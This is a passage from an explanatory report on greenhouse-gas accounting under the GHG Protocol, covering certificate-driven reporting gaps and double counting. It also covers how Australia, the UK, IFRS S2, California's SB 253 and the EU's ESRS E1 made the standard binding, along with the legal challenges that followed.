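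They also estimate that demand for certificates would have had to grow about a hundredfold before it affected supply. In a database of 2,000 of the world's largest listed companies, 97 used the market-based method to report lower emissions, by a combined 22.2 million tonnes a year. This corresponded to about 1 per cent of the world's renewable generation in 2015. The estimate is rough and now old. Brander and colleagues also accept that certificates might help to finance new plants if demand passed that threshold, particularly as renewables get cheaper. But in the market studies they cite, income from voluntary certificates in the United States was too low and uncertain to change investment decisions, and a Dutch study reached a similar conclusion. The criticism doesn't apply to certificates that American utilities must hold by law, which have increased renewable generation.

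Brander and colleagues use two otherwise identical companies to show the effect on readers. Company A buys certificates for all its electricity, reports zero for Scope 2, and announces a 30 per cent cut in its total emissions. Company B spends the same money on efficiency and uses 10 per cent less electricity. Investors who compare the reports will prefer A, but only B has reduced the demand for fossil power. If B has to calculate its emissions using the residual mix, which has higher emissions per unit of electricity than the grid average, it looks even worse.

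In 2022 Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues estimated how much this affects reported progress. They examined emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019 at 115 companies with approved science-based targets. They separated ordinary certificates from those that came with power purchase agreements, under which a company commits to buy from a particular generator for ten years or more. Such a commitment can help the generator borrow to build a new plant, so they treated these certificates as likely to lead to new generation.

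The companies reported a combined reduction of 31 per cent. About two-thirds of it came from certificates that had probably not added any renewable power, and without those the reduction was about 10 per cent. Over four years, the reported reduction averages almost 8 percentage points a year, and the reduction without the certificates averages 2.5. The Science Based Targets initiative requires at least 4.2 for a target in line with 1.5°C of warming. Most of the remaining 10 per cent came from cleaner grids, while the companies' own electricity use went up.

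The 10 per cent figure depends on the assumption that ordinary certificates had no effect. The market studies support this, but nobody can observe what investors would have built without income from certificates. Even so, the assumption would have to be badly wrong to close the 21-point gap. Companies with approved targets may buy more certificates than others, so the result may not hold for companies in general.

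Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, applied three stricter rules to 206 companies: a limit on the distance of the power plants, a limit on their age, and a requirement for a power purchase agreement. With all three, the companies' combined emissions reduction fell from 21 to 17 per cent, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28 to 50 per cent. An accounting rule can thus have a small effect on the overall trend and still determine whether a particular company is on track to meet its target. A few companies would do better under the stricter rules because they had replaced weak certificates with better ones.

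Brander and colleagues suggest several reasons why the method still won acceptance. Certificates are a cheap way for buyers to meet a target, and they give sellers extra income from power they would generate anyway. The EPA and the conservation group WWF, which might have objected, had set up their own programmes for trading renewable claims. The Protocol relied partly on funding from companies with an interest in the certificate trade, and the 2015 guidance seems to have been its first text with large financial consequences for particular groups. These reasons are best read as Brander and colleagues present them, as a starting point for research, because an interest in the outcome does not prove influence over it.

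Fortune (2026) reports that a draft revision of the Protocol would let companies claim clean power only if it was generated on the same grid and in the same hour as their electricity use. Brander (2026), in *Responses to GHG Protocol Scope 2 Public Consultation*, objects that even this version does not measure emissions from the sources a company's value chain actually uses.

### Why one tonne appears in several accounts

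Certificates can remove a tonne from a company's account. Under the scopes, several companies can also count the same tonne, as with the power plant whose 20 tonnes became 60. This is deliberate, because each company can help reduce the emissions in a different way. GHG Protocol's Scope 3 standard gives the example of electricity for a household appliance. The generator can switch fuels, the user can run the appliance less wastefully, the manufacturer can design a better one, and the shop can stock more efficient models.

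The overlap does no harm when a company uses its inventory for management. IKEA surveyed its customers and calculated that their trips to its stores made up 66 per cent of the emissions in its inventory. Those emissions came from customers' cars, but IKEA could use the figure to decide where to build stores and whether to offer home delivery, without anyone settling whose emissions they were.

The overlap does matter once someone uses the totals to charge or blame companies. If a government taxed every company on all three scopes, the generator, the user, the manufacturer and the shop would all pay for the same tonne. A court that divided climate damages in proportion to reported totals would also count that tonne more than once. To limit double counting, the GHG Protocol defined Scopes 1 and 2 so that no two companies would count the same tonne within the same scope.

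That protection works only if the partners in a joint venture choose the same boundary approach. Suppose the firm that runs the invented company's plant owns the other 60 per cent. If both use operational control, the operator reports 60,000 tonnes and the company reports none, so the total is correct. If the company uses equity share and the operator uses operational control, they report 24,000 and 60,000 tonnes, a total of 84,000 from a plant that emits 60,000. If they swap approaches, the operator reports 36,000 tonnes and the company none, so 24,000 tonnes appear in neither firm's Scope 1. The Corporate Standard permits all these combinations.

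No single approach identifies who will pay for a liability. The Corporate Standard notes that the operator usually has to comply with regulations, but the group that owns a share or has financial control often pays the final bill. According to the standard, equity share is the most complete guide to a company's financial risk, while the control approaches are better for judging managers, who can be held responsible only for what they control.

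The Protocol allows double counting between companies in Scope 3 and warns users not to add companies' figures together. *An audit of corporate decarbonisation ambition against low carbon futures*, a 2026 paper, puts the sum of companies' Scope 3 disclosures for the 2021–22 financial year at about 211 per cent of annual global emissions, even though many companies disclose nothing. The sum is this high partly because companies' figures overlap and partly because manufacturers report a product's lifetime emissions in the year of sale. Electronics companies accounted for 34 per cent of the sum, mostly from the use of their products.

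### What companies leave out of Scope 3

A total that is too high for the world can still be too low for individual companies. Klaaßen and Stoll (2021), in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, examined 56 large technology companies. Some published different figures in different places. Some did not meet the minimum boundary of a category, and others left out relevant categories altogether. Klaaßen and Stoll filled the gaps so that every company's account covered the same activities:

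| | Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Companies' own figures | 360 |
| Omitted upstream emissions | 202 |
| Omitted downstream emissions | 189 |
| Harmonised total | 751 |

The harmonised total is more than double what the companies had reported. It is an estimate because outsiders cannot measure undisclosed emissions, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The omissions were concentrated in a few categories, which suggests that a short list of compulsory categories for each industry could fix much of the problem.

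The Corporate Standard makes Scope 3 optional, so an omission does not necessarily break the rules. But a company that leaves out its largest category will look cleaner than a competitor that reports in full, which puts the companies that disclose most at a disadvantage.

Complete reports can be hard to check too. As the *Audit of corporate decarbonisation ambition* explains, a manufacturer estimates the emissions from the use of its products based on their energy consumption, the local power mix and their expected lifespan. Outsiders cannot work out how much of the total belongs to any one year without detailed figures on product specifications and on sales over many years. Few readers would notice if a company assumed its laptops would last four years instead of five, which would cut its reported emissions from their use by a fifth.

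### The defence of flexible rules

One defence of the Protocol is that its critics judge it by a purpose it never had, and for Scope 3 this is correct. The Scope 3 standard states that it is "not designed to support comparisons between companies", and adds that valid comparisons would need consistent methods and data, and further information such as emissions relative to a company's size or output. GHG Protocol designed the rules so that a company could compare its emissions with those of its own earlier years.

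The Corporate Standard has careful rules for that task. In one of its examples, a company emits 50 tonnes in its base year, the year against which it measures progress. It then grows, buys another firm's factory, and emits 80 tonnes in year three. The factory emitted 15 tonnes in the base year under its previous owner, so the company must raise its base-year figure to 65. The increase is then 23 per cent instead of 60. The rule also prevents a company from appearing to cut its emissions by selling a factory that goes on polluting under a new owner. The company still decides how large a change must be before it recalculates.

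The defence is weaker for Scopes 1 and 2. One stated aim of the GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard was greater consistency "among various companies and GHG programs", so letting companies choose from three boundaries was a compromise.

The compromise probably helped the standard to spread. Green's interviews suggest that companies stayed in the coalition partly because they could avoid rules they disliked. BP and Shell, both early funders, used different boundaries, so a single compulsory boundary would have forced at least one of them to change its system. But flexibility cannot have been enough on its own, because the UN Environment Programme's rival indicator also left users a great deal of freedom and few organisations adopted it. Nobody tried a stricter Protocol, so it is not known whether one would have failed.

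This freedom may help recruit volunteers, but it is less useful to a government, which can compel companies to report. The Corporate Standard anticipated that governments would usually require operational control, because responsibility for compliance generally falls on the operator. Legislators can write that choice into law, but if they only tell companies to follow the Protocol, the companies keep all three options. The Protocol may yet reduce the number. In draft slides for a working group in November 2025, GHG Protocol (2025) considered keeping all three, dropping some, or requiring a single approach to make companies' figures easier to compare.

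## The legal routes by which the carbon standard became binding

A government that wants companies to report their emissions can use a private standard in several ways. It can copy the standard's definitions into a statute or recommend the standard in official guidance. It can require companies to follow one named edition, name the standard without specifying an edition, or only tell companies to consider it. It can also make the standard a condition for selling to the state. Legislators and agencies have used all of these methods with the GHG Protocol. Their choice determines who can change companies' duties later and what a company risks if it departs from the standard.

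### Why companies adopted the standard before governments did

Australia's parliament borrowed the scopes in 2007, and Britain began to require emissions figures from listed companies in 2013. California's statute, the international reporting standard IFRS S2 and the EU's climate reporting rules all date from 2023. The first edition of the Corporate Standard had come out in 2001, and by 2023 most large companies that disclosed their emissions used the Protocol. Their accountants, auditors and software suppliers knew how it worked.

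This made legislating easier, because a government that cites the Protocol doesn't have to build its own accounting system, and many of the companies affected already have the data.

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a private body that writes disclosure standards for investors, gave similar reasons for building its standard IFRS S2 on the Protocol. It described the Corporate Standard as the world's most commonly used standard for measuring emissions, in reasoning reprinted in its *Amendments to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Disclosures* (2025). Brazil, India, Mexico, the Philippines, the UK and other countries already referred to the Corporate Standard directly.

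For California's first reporting season, the state agreed to accept reports that companies had already prepared for another programme or a voluntary initiative, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). A company could therefore meet its new legal duty with a document it had written before the duty applied.

Widespread use in the market made the Protocol the cheapest choice, but the ISSB lists Australia, China, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as jurisdictions that require companies to use national measurement schemes instead. Public bodies can evidently write such rules, and a government that already has its own scheme saves little by switching to the Protocol.

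### Definitions copied into a statute

When legislators copy a private definition into law, its author has no further say over the legal wording. Australia did this with the National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act 2007, which requires corporations above certain thresholds to report emissions and energy use from facilities under their operational control. The legislation defines both "scope 1 emission" and "scope 2 emission". Scope 1 is gas released "as a direct result of" the activities that make up a facility.

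These are recognisably the Protocol's categories, but Australia applied them to facilities and left out Scope 3. It also chose one boundary approach where the Protocol offers three. A government minister sets the calculation methods and must keep them up to date. If WRI and WBCSD redefined Scope 2, an Australian company's duty under the act would not change. Australia can therefore use the Protocol's vocabulary and still be on the ISSB's list of countries with their own schemes.

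### Official guidance

Britain names the private standard in guidance rather than in binding regulations. Regulations made in 2013 require quoted companies to state their annual emissions from "activities for which that company is responsible" and to name the method they used, but do not prescribe one. Separate government guidance recommends a widely recognised standard and gives the Protocol as an example. In 2019 the government extended a version of the duty to large unlisted companies.

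A British company that ignores the guidance commits no offence, provided it reports the required figures and explains its method. The guidance still has force because a finance director who follows it doesn't have to defend an unusual choice to auditors or investors. The government can revise the guidance without new legislation. But because the guidance is optional, two companies can obey the same regulations while using different reporting boundaries, which makes their figures harder to compare.

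### A dated reference in IFRS S2

A dated reference ties a rule to one edition of a standard. IFRS S2 requires companies to measure emissions "in accordance with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol: A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (2004)". If WRI and WBCSD publish a new edition, companies that report under IFRS S2 must keep using the old one until the ISSB changes the reference. For Scope 3, IFRS S2 uses the 15 categories in the 2011 edition of the Scope 3 standard.

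The ISSB also specified that companies apply the Corporate Standard only where it is consistent with IFRS S2. For instance, a company cannot rely on that standard to justify leaving out Scope 3 emissions, which IFRS S2 requires it to disclose.

IFRS S2 binds companies only where a government or stock exchange adopts it. The ISSB, which issued the standard, is part of the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit corporation registered in Delaware, and cannot compel any company to report. Where the standard is adopted, companies follow measurement rules that WRI and WBCSD wrote, the ISSB selected, and a government or exchange then accepted.

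The number of these jurisdictions depends on what counts as adoption. The GHG Protocol's figure of more than 40 includes jurisdictions that have only proposed to adopt IFRS S2. In June 2025 the IFRS Foundation counted 36 that had adopted or otherwise used the ISSB's standards or were finalising steps towards doing so. It published detailed profiles of only 17, and 14 of those were aiming for full adoption. So about 40 jurisdictions have at least started the process, but fewer have a binding rule in force.

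### The December 2025 amendments to IFRS S2

IFRS S2 has always let a company use a different method if a public authority or a stock exchange requires one. The original wording left it unclear whether this relief applied when the requirement covered only part of a group. In December 2025 the ISSB amended the text to cover companies subject to such a requirement "in whole or in part". The part can be a subsidiary, a branch or a single asset such as a power plant.

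Suppose a group reports under IFRS S2 and owns a subsidiary in Australia that has to use the national scheme. The group can now use the subsidiary's Australian figures in its own report, but only while the Australian requirement applies. It must apply the Protocol to the rest of its operations, disclose each method it uses and explain why.

The group's total is then the sum of figures from two methods. The ISSB concluded that this would not significantly affect comparability, because it was only clarifying an existing relief and most investors and other report users who commented broadly supported the change. It also expects companies to show the amounts from each method separately where the difference is material. This breakdown helps careful readers of the full report, but anyone who takes only the total from a database will miss it.

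The ISSB made a similar change for global warming potentials. Companies normally have to use the latest values from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but a part of a company that must by law use older values may now keep using them. The panel's latest report counts a tonne of methane from non-fossil sources, such as landfills, as 27 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, compared with 28 in the previous report.

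Another amendment lets companies limit the Protocol's category 15, investments, to the emissions they finance through loans and investments. They may exclude emissions linked to derivatives, to securities issues they arrange for clients, and to insurance underwriting. All of these changes apply to reporting periods that begin on or after 1 January 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. The ISSB did not need approval from WRI or WBCSD for any of them, because it controls how much of the Protocol its standard uses.

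### An undated reference in California's SB 253

An undated reference names a standard without fixing the edition, so the rule changes when the standard's author revises it. The main carbon example is California's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (SB 253), enacted in October 2023. It applies to businesses formed under US law that do business in California and had total revenue of more than $1 billion in the previous financial year.

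These companies must measure and report their emissions "in conformance with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol standards and guidance". The clause names the Corporate Standard, the Scope 3 standard and their authors, WRI and WBCSD, but gives no year for either standard. Read literally, it lets the two organisations change the duties of large American companies by publishing a new edition. Courts may read it more narrowly, because constitutions limit how far a legislature can delegate its power.

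GHG Protocol is preparing a new edition. Its *CS Full TWG Meeting 8* (2026), the minutes of a working group meeting in August, lists a July 2026 development plan for a "Consolidated Corporate Standard". If that becomes the title, the statute will name a document that GHG Protocol has replaced, though the statute's general words "standards and guidance" would probably cover the new one.

The statute also defines the three scopes itself, in terms close to the Protocol's, so it combines copied definitions with an undated reference. If a future edition of the Protocol moved a source from one scope to another, the two could conflict, and the statute doesn't specify which would prevail. IFRS S2 avoids this problem by giving its own text priority.

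The Protocol also limits what California can require. Under another clause of the act, companies do not have to report emissions beyond those the Protocol requires in each scope. If WRI and WBCSD made a category optional, the state could lose its power under the act to require companies to report it.

The California Air Resources Board, which administers the law, may review other accounting standards only from 2033, and it has no duty to do so. It can then replace the Protocol with a "globally recognized alternative" if it finds that this would better serve the act's goals. It must first consult investors, consumer and environmental justice groups, emissions experts and companies with a strong record of disclosure, among others. The legislature, however, can amend the act at any time.

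The board was supposed to adopt its regulation by 1 July 2025 but missed the date. In March 2026 a software supplier's bulletin, EQS's *Regulatory Updates* (2026), gave the first reporting deadline as 10 August. The board withdrew its draft from legal review in late June and reissued it with changes. The remaining timetable is:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2026 | The regulation takes effect |
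| 10 November 2026 | First Scope 1 and 2 reports are due |
| 2027 | Scope 3 reports are due under the statute, but a court order currently stops the state from requiring them |
| 2030 | Scope 1 and 2 figures need reasonable assurance, and Scope 3 figures need limited assurance |
| 2033 | The board may consider another standard |

Assurance is an independent check of the figures. With limited assurance, the checker reports only whether they found anything to suggest the figures are wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more work and is closer to a financial audit. Scope 1 and 2 figures need limited assurance until 2030, although the board has been lenient about the first reports.

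In the first year the board asked for much less than the statute's wording suggests. WilmerHale explains that companies that had Scope 1 and 2 data, or were collecting it, by 5 December 2024 could submit an existing report or fill in the board's template. Other companies could state on company letterhead that they were not submitting a report because they neither had the data nor were collecting it by then. On that date the board issued a notice promising not to penalise incomplete first reports from companies that acted in good faith. The 2026 filings will therefore be a poor guide to how closely companies conform to the Protocol.

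The maximum penalty is $500,000 per company per reporting year, which is 0.05 per cent of revenue for the smallest companies covered. Companies face no penalty for errors in Scope 3 figures if they had a reasonable basis and acted in good faith. Between 2027 and 2030 the board can penalise companies over Scope 3 only for failing to file. For many companies the publicity may matter more than the fine, because the act requires a website where anyone can look up and compare the reports.

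### A duty to consider the standard in ESRS E1

European Sustainability Reporting Standard E1 (ESRS E1) contains the EU's rules on climate disclosure. The European Commission adopts such standards as EU law, on advice from EFRAG, a non-profit association in Belgium. The original 2023 text required companies to "consider the principles, requirements and guidance" of the 2004 Corporate Standard. The simplified text, published as EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2026), requires them only to "consider" the Corporate Standard, and the EU's own requirements always take precedence.

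On an ordinary reading, a company that has to consider a standard must know what the standard requires but may depart from it, which is a weaker duty than California's "in conformance with". ESRS E1 also gives a year for each Protocol document it mentions, so it refers to specific editions. Companies may also consider a 2021 Commission recommendation or the 2018 edition of ISO 14064-1. When they screen their value chains for significant emissions, they may use the ISO standard's categories of indirect emissions instead of the Protocol's 15.

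EFRAG's July 2025 draft told companies to "take into account the principles and requirements of" the Protocol's Scope 2 guidance. The November version, EFRAG's *[Draft] Amended ESRS E1* (2025), replaced this phrase with "consider". The change may have been purely editorial, since the revision aimed to shorten the standards, and the new text still draws attention to the Protocol's quality criteria for energy contracts and certificates.

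The Commission made a more important change to the organisational boundary. The 2023 text had replaced the Protocol's choice of three approaches with an "additive approach". According to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS Delegated Act* (2026), a company started with the businesses in its consolidated financial statements and added emissions from other sites under its operational control. EFRAG proposed starting from financial control and requiring separate figures based on operational control where the first set gave an inadequate picture. The Commission instead let companies choose any of the Protocol's three approaches.

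The hypothetical company that owns 40 per cent of a plant run by another firm can count 24,000 tonnes from the plant under equity share, or none under operational control. As a safeguard, the Commission added a requirement that companies split their Scope 1 and 2 emissions between the consolidated group and everything else. EU rules on leased assets and joint operations also override whichever approach a company picks.

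*Revised EU sustainability reporting standards adopted*, a commentary from the campaigning law firm Frank Bold, objects that companies can choose whichever boundary makes their emissions look lowest. Belgium's institute of auditors (IBR-IRE), which has less of a stake in stricter rules, also expects a possible loss of comparability. Its comparison of the two texts, *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS (3 July 2026) vs EFRAG Technical* (2026), adds that the new rule may fit better with companies' existing accounting methods.

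In the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), the European Commission explains that a choice of boundary brings the EU closer to global reporting standards. The most important of those is IFRS S2, which relies on the 2004 Corporate Standard. The EU had removed this choice, which WRI and WBCSD gave to voluntary reporters, and restored it three years later partly because IFRS S2 had kept it. Frank Bold adds that EFRAG's rejected proposal followed recommendations from the working group that is now revising the Protocol. The Commission may therefore have restored a choice that the next edition of the Protocol will restrict.

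### A condition for selling to the government

A government can also make a standard a condition of its contracts. In November 2022 the Biden administration proposed requiring firms with more than $7.5 million in federal contracts in the previous year to prepare an inventory of their Scope 1 and 2 emissions under the Corporate Standard. Those with more than $50 million would also have had to report Scope 3 emissions, disclose through CDP, and set targets validated by the Science Based Targets initiative.

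A supplier that failed to do this would have risked being classed as "nonresponsible", the procurement term for a firm unfit to receive a contract. The government could have enforced the proposal without courts or fines by withholding contracts, on which it spends more than $600 billion a year. The proposal also relied on more private bodies than the other forms do, because large suppliers would have needed both approval from the Science Based Targets initiative and an emissions account that followed the Protocol's rules. The agencies withdrew it in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, so no supplier had to comply.

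The forms of uptake put control in different hands:

| Form and example | Who can change the rule | Who checks compliance | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied definitions (Australia, 2007) | Parliament, and a minister for the calculation methods | The Clean Energy Regulator | Civil penalties |
| Official guidance (UK) | The government | Auditors and the Financial Reporting Council, against the regulations | Nothing for ignoring the guidance; possible fines for directors if required figures are missing |
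| Dated reference (IFRS S2) | The ISSB, then each adopting jurisdiction | National regulators and auditors | Depends on national law |
| Undated reference (SB 253) | WRI and WBCSD through new editions; the legislature; the Air Resources Board from 2033 | Independent assurance providers and the Board | Up to $500,000 a year |
| Duty to consider (ESRS E1) | The European Commission, on EFRAG's advice | Assurance providers and national authorities | Penalties under national law |
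| Purchasing condition (US proposal, 2022) | Federal procurement agencies | Contracting officers | Loss of eligibility for contracts |

Only the undated reference lets WRI and WBCSD change companies' legal duties directly. Under the other routes, a public authority or the ISSB has to act first. The strongest wording does not always carry the heaviest penalty. California requires full conformance but caps its fine at $500,000, while a large federal supplier could have lost contracts worth a hundred times as much.

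### Where governments have retreated

The Securities and Exchange Commission made the most prominent attempt at a national rule in the United States. In March 2022 it proposed that listed companies report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and that many also report Scope 3. The final rule of March 2024 dropped Scope 3 and required only larger companies to report Scope 1 and 2, and only where the figures were material to investors. The commission wrote its own definitions, based on the Protocol's, and let companies choose their method if they described it.

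Opponents sued at once, and the commission suspended the rule in April 2024 while the case went on. After the change of administration, it voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule. The appeals court paused the case that September until the commission either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence, and no company has had to report under the rule.

The EU has kept its reporting duty but applies it to far fewer companies. The original directive would have covered about 50,000, including many with only 250 employees. A company now has to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and a net turnover above €450 million, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026). Member states have until March 2027 to write the new thresholds into national law.

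Those companies also have less to report. The European Commission says EFRAG's revised draft cut mandatory data points by 61 per cent, and cites an EFRAG estimate that companies and their suppliers would save about €4.7 billion between 2027 and 2031. The estimate covers EFRAG's proposal rather than the final text, and it leaves out the value of the lost information, which EFRAG found too hard to quantify. According to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*, the simplified standards entered into force on 10 November 2026, the day California's first reports were due. They apply to financial years from 2027, and companies may use them a year early.

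Britain has softened its plans too. Holder (2026) reports in *'Comply or explain'* that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates listed companies, has dropped its plan to require reporting under the new UK sustainability standards, which are based on the ISSB's. From 2027 listed companies will be able to either follow the standards or explain why they do not. Britain is still counted among the jurisdictions adopting IFRS S2, which is a good reason to treat such counts with caution.

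In all three places, officials reduced the number of companies that must report or the amount they must disclose, but none replaced the Protocol's scopes with another way of dividing emissions. A company that is no longer legally required to report may still need the same figures for a lender, a customer or a parent company in another country.

### Whether mandatory reporting reduced emissions

The best evidence comes from studies that compare companies or plants subject to a reporting requirement with similar ones that were not, before and after the requirement began. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It filters out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a general rise in fuel prices.

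*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) examines Britain's 2013 rule by comparing listed companies incorporated in the UK with listed companies elsewhere in Europe. It measures both groups' emissions using verified data from plants in the EU's emissions trading system. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

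This is a strong design because companies could not lower their measured emissions by buying certificates or choosing another boundary. Each plant's emissions were already public before 2013. The new rule required companies to publish a total in their annual reports, so the result suggests that publishing a company-level figure can itself have an effect. But Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for power generation in the same year, so the estimate depends on how well the study separates the effects of the two policies.

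Since 2010, the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required most US facilities that emit over 25,000 tonnes a year to report their emissions. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent after the EPA published the data, while facilities that measured their emissions without disclosing them did not. Tomar attributes the cut to managers comparing their sites with competitors' sites and worrying about future regulation if their own looked worse. If that is right, much of the benefit depends on comparable figures, which the Protocol's flexible boundaries make harder to produce.

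Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied only power plants. Plants under the programme reduced their emissions per unit of electricity by 7 per cent relative to plants outside it, and the effect was stronger for plants owned by listed companies. But firms with both kinds of plant shifted emissions to the ones that did not have to report. Part of the reported improvement therefore came from moving emissions to other plants, and a study that looked only at reporting plants would overstate the benefit to the climate.

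The three estimates are all 7 to 8 per cent, although they cover different countries and the power plant study measured emission rates rather than totals. All of them concern gas released at industrial sites and measured by government-prescribed methods. They support mandatory disclosure of Scope 1 emissions from large plants, but provide little evidence about Scope 2 or Scope 3. A comparable study of Scope 2 would need to measure companies' electricity use and the grid's emissions rather than rely on reported figures, which companies can lower with certificates.

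## Legal limits on duties built on private standards

Critics of laws that borrow private standards have raised the legal objections that a private body should not be able to change the law, that people must be able to read the rules they have to obey, and that a duty to publish emissions or risks forces a company to speak. So far, only the speech objection has stopped part of California's climate legislation. The objection to private lawmaking may become more pressing when the new edition of the GHG Protocol comes out.

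### Private power to change the law

The delegation objection starts from the principle that only a legislature, or officials acting on its instructions, may make law. If a private body can change people's legal duties without needing an official's approval, it is in effect making law. Voters cannot remove its members, and it may favour some of the companies bound by its rules.

The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in Carter v. Carter Coal (1936). Congress had let the larger coal producers, together with representatives of most miners, set working hours and wages for the whole industry. The court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers who set the rules might have interests opposed to those of the others who had to follow them.

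Private bodies can still help set legal requirements if a government agency makes the final decision. In Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940), the US Supreme Court upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The court applied similar reasoning in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), a case about a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for schools, rural areas and poorer households. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set what phone companies pay. The challengers argued that the commission rubber-stamps the figures. The court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because the commission writes the rules the company must follow and makes the final decision. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson,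 in a separate opinion, doubted that the Constitution contains a distinct rule against delegation to private bodies.

On this reasoning, a legal reference to a specific edition of a standard is easy to defend, because officials can read that edition before they adopt it. When US federal agencies incorporate a document into their regulations, the Federal Register's rules limit the reference to the approved edition.

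Undated references are hard to defend because no official approves the new edition. A state therefore cannot use the defense that succeeded in 1940 and 2025, that a public official had the final say. The same problem can arise even when the reference is dated. IFRS S2 cites the 2004 edition, but a country that adopts IFRS S2 "as amended from time to time" leaves the choice of edition to the ISSB, which is also a private body.

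State courts have disagreed about laws that refer to private standards. In 1919 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a law that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, a private document that its authors could revise. In 1953 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a pharmacy law that relied on the United States Pharmacopoeia, a private reference work on medicines. The court reasoned that the Pharmacopoeia's authors wrote it for the medical professions and were not exercising any power that Wisconsin had given them.

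California's courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that rely on outside standards. In Kugler v. Yocum (1968), the state's supreme court let the city of Alhambra tie its firefighters' pay to the average paid by the city and the county of Los Angeles. The court reasoned that Alhambra's voters would be making the basic policy choice and that Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay. California could defend SB 253 in the same way, because the legislature decided which companies must report, which scopes they must cover and when they must start, while WRI and WBCSD write their rules for companies worldwide.

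That defence weakens as more laws cite the Protocol. The people who write it now know that a new edition could change legal duties in California, and companies with those duties help to write it. A court could avoid the issue by reading SB 253 to mean only the editions that existed in October 2023, as California courts have sometimes done when one law refers to another. The Air Resources Board could also adopt each new edition by regulation, which would supply the missing official approval. No court has had to decide the issue yet, because the business groups that sued over SB 253 relied on free speech, federal supremacy and limits on a state's power over interstate commerce.

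### Access to privately owned rules

The access objection is that nobody should have to pay a private owner to learn what the law requires. Standards bodies reply that sales fund much of their work, and that if copies were free, governments would have to pay for the work or do without it.

ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org tested these positions in the United States. ASTM International, which writes technical standards for materials and products, and two other bodies sued a non-profit that had posted their standards online. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that non-commercial posting of standards that have become law is fair use, an exception to copyright. The court reasoned that the non-profit had to copy the full text to tell people what the law is, and that the evidence of lost sales was inconclusive. The judges did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright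 when a law incorporates it. They also did not order anyone to publish the standards, so the ruling does not guarantee public access to them.

The EU Court of Justice went further in March 2024. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them about toy safety. Private European bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a manufacturer that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding EU law. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. It did not abolish the copyright in them, but it held that the public interest in reading them overrode those commercial interests.

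Private standards outside that system have weaker protection. In 2022 the same court considered an EU tobacco directive that relied on ISO methods for measuring tar and nicotine in cigarettes. It held that the EU could apply the methods to tobacco companies, which could get them from standards bodies, but not to the general public, because the EU had not published them in its Official Journal.

This objection largely doesn't apply to the GHG Protocol, because anyone can download its standards for free. But ISO, which normally sells its standards, is helping to prepare the Protocol's next edition. If that edition were available only for a fee, an American company might have to buy it to learn its duties under SB 253, and members of the public would need it to check the company's report. AI tests pose a different problem, because their creators often keep the questions secret to stop developers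 from training models on the answers.

### Compelled speech and the three levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. The challengers argue that when California orders a company to publish an emissions figure, it forces the company to speak against its will. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* adds that the state's legislators openly meant to shame and pressure companies. This objection would apply equally if the state had written the accounting rules itself.

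Courts have never treated every compulsory disclosure as unconstitutional, since that would threaten food labels and financial accounts. They apply one of three tests:

- The most lenient comes from Zauderer, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require factual, uncontroversial information about a company's products or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.
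- Intermediate scrutiny is the usual test for commercial speech. The state must have a substantial interest, the rule must directly advance it, and the rule must not restrict or compel much more speech than necessary.
- Under strict scrutiny the state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Few laws survive this test.

The legal test a court applies often decides the case. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *California Wins Key Victory in Ongoing Challenge to Its Climate Disclosure Laws*, the district court applied the Zauderer test to SB 253 in August 2025 and refused to block the statute.

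### The ruling in Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez

The business groups appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The case also covered SB 261, a companion law that would make companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue report their climate-related financial risks every two years. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) cites the opinion's estimate that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

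At the hearing in January 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, the judges were already looking for a line between standardised factual data and reports that depend on judgement. Their decision of 9 November produced three results:

| Disclosure | Kind of speech | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 (SB 253) | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Valid |
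| Scope 3 (SB 253) | Non-commercial | Strict scrutiny | Invalid |
| Climate-related financial risk (SB 261) | Non-commercial | Strict scrutiny | Invalid |

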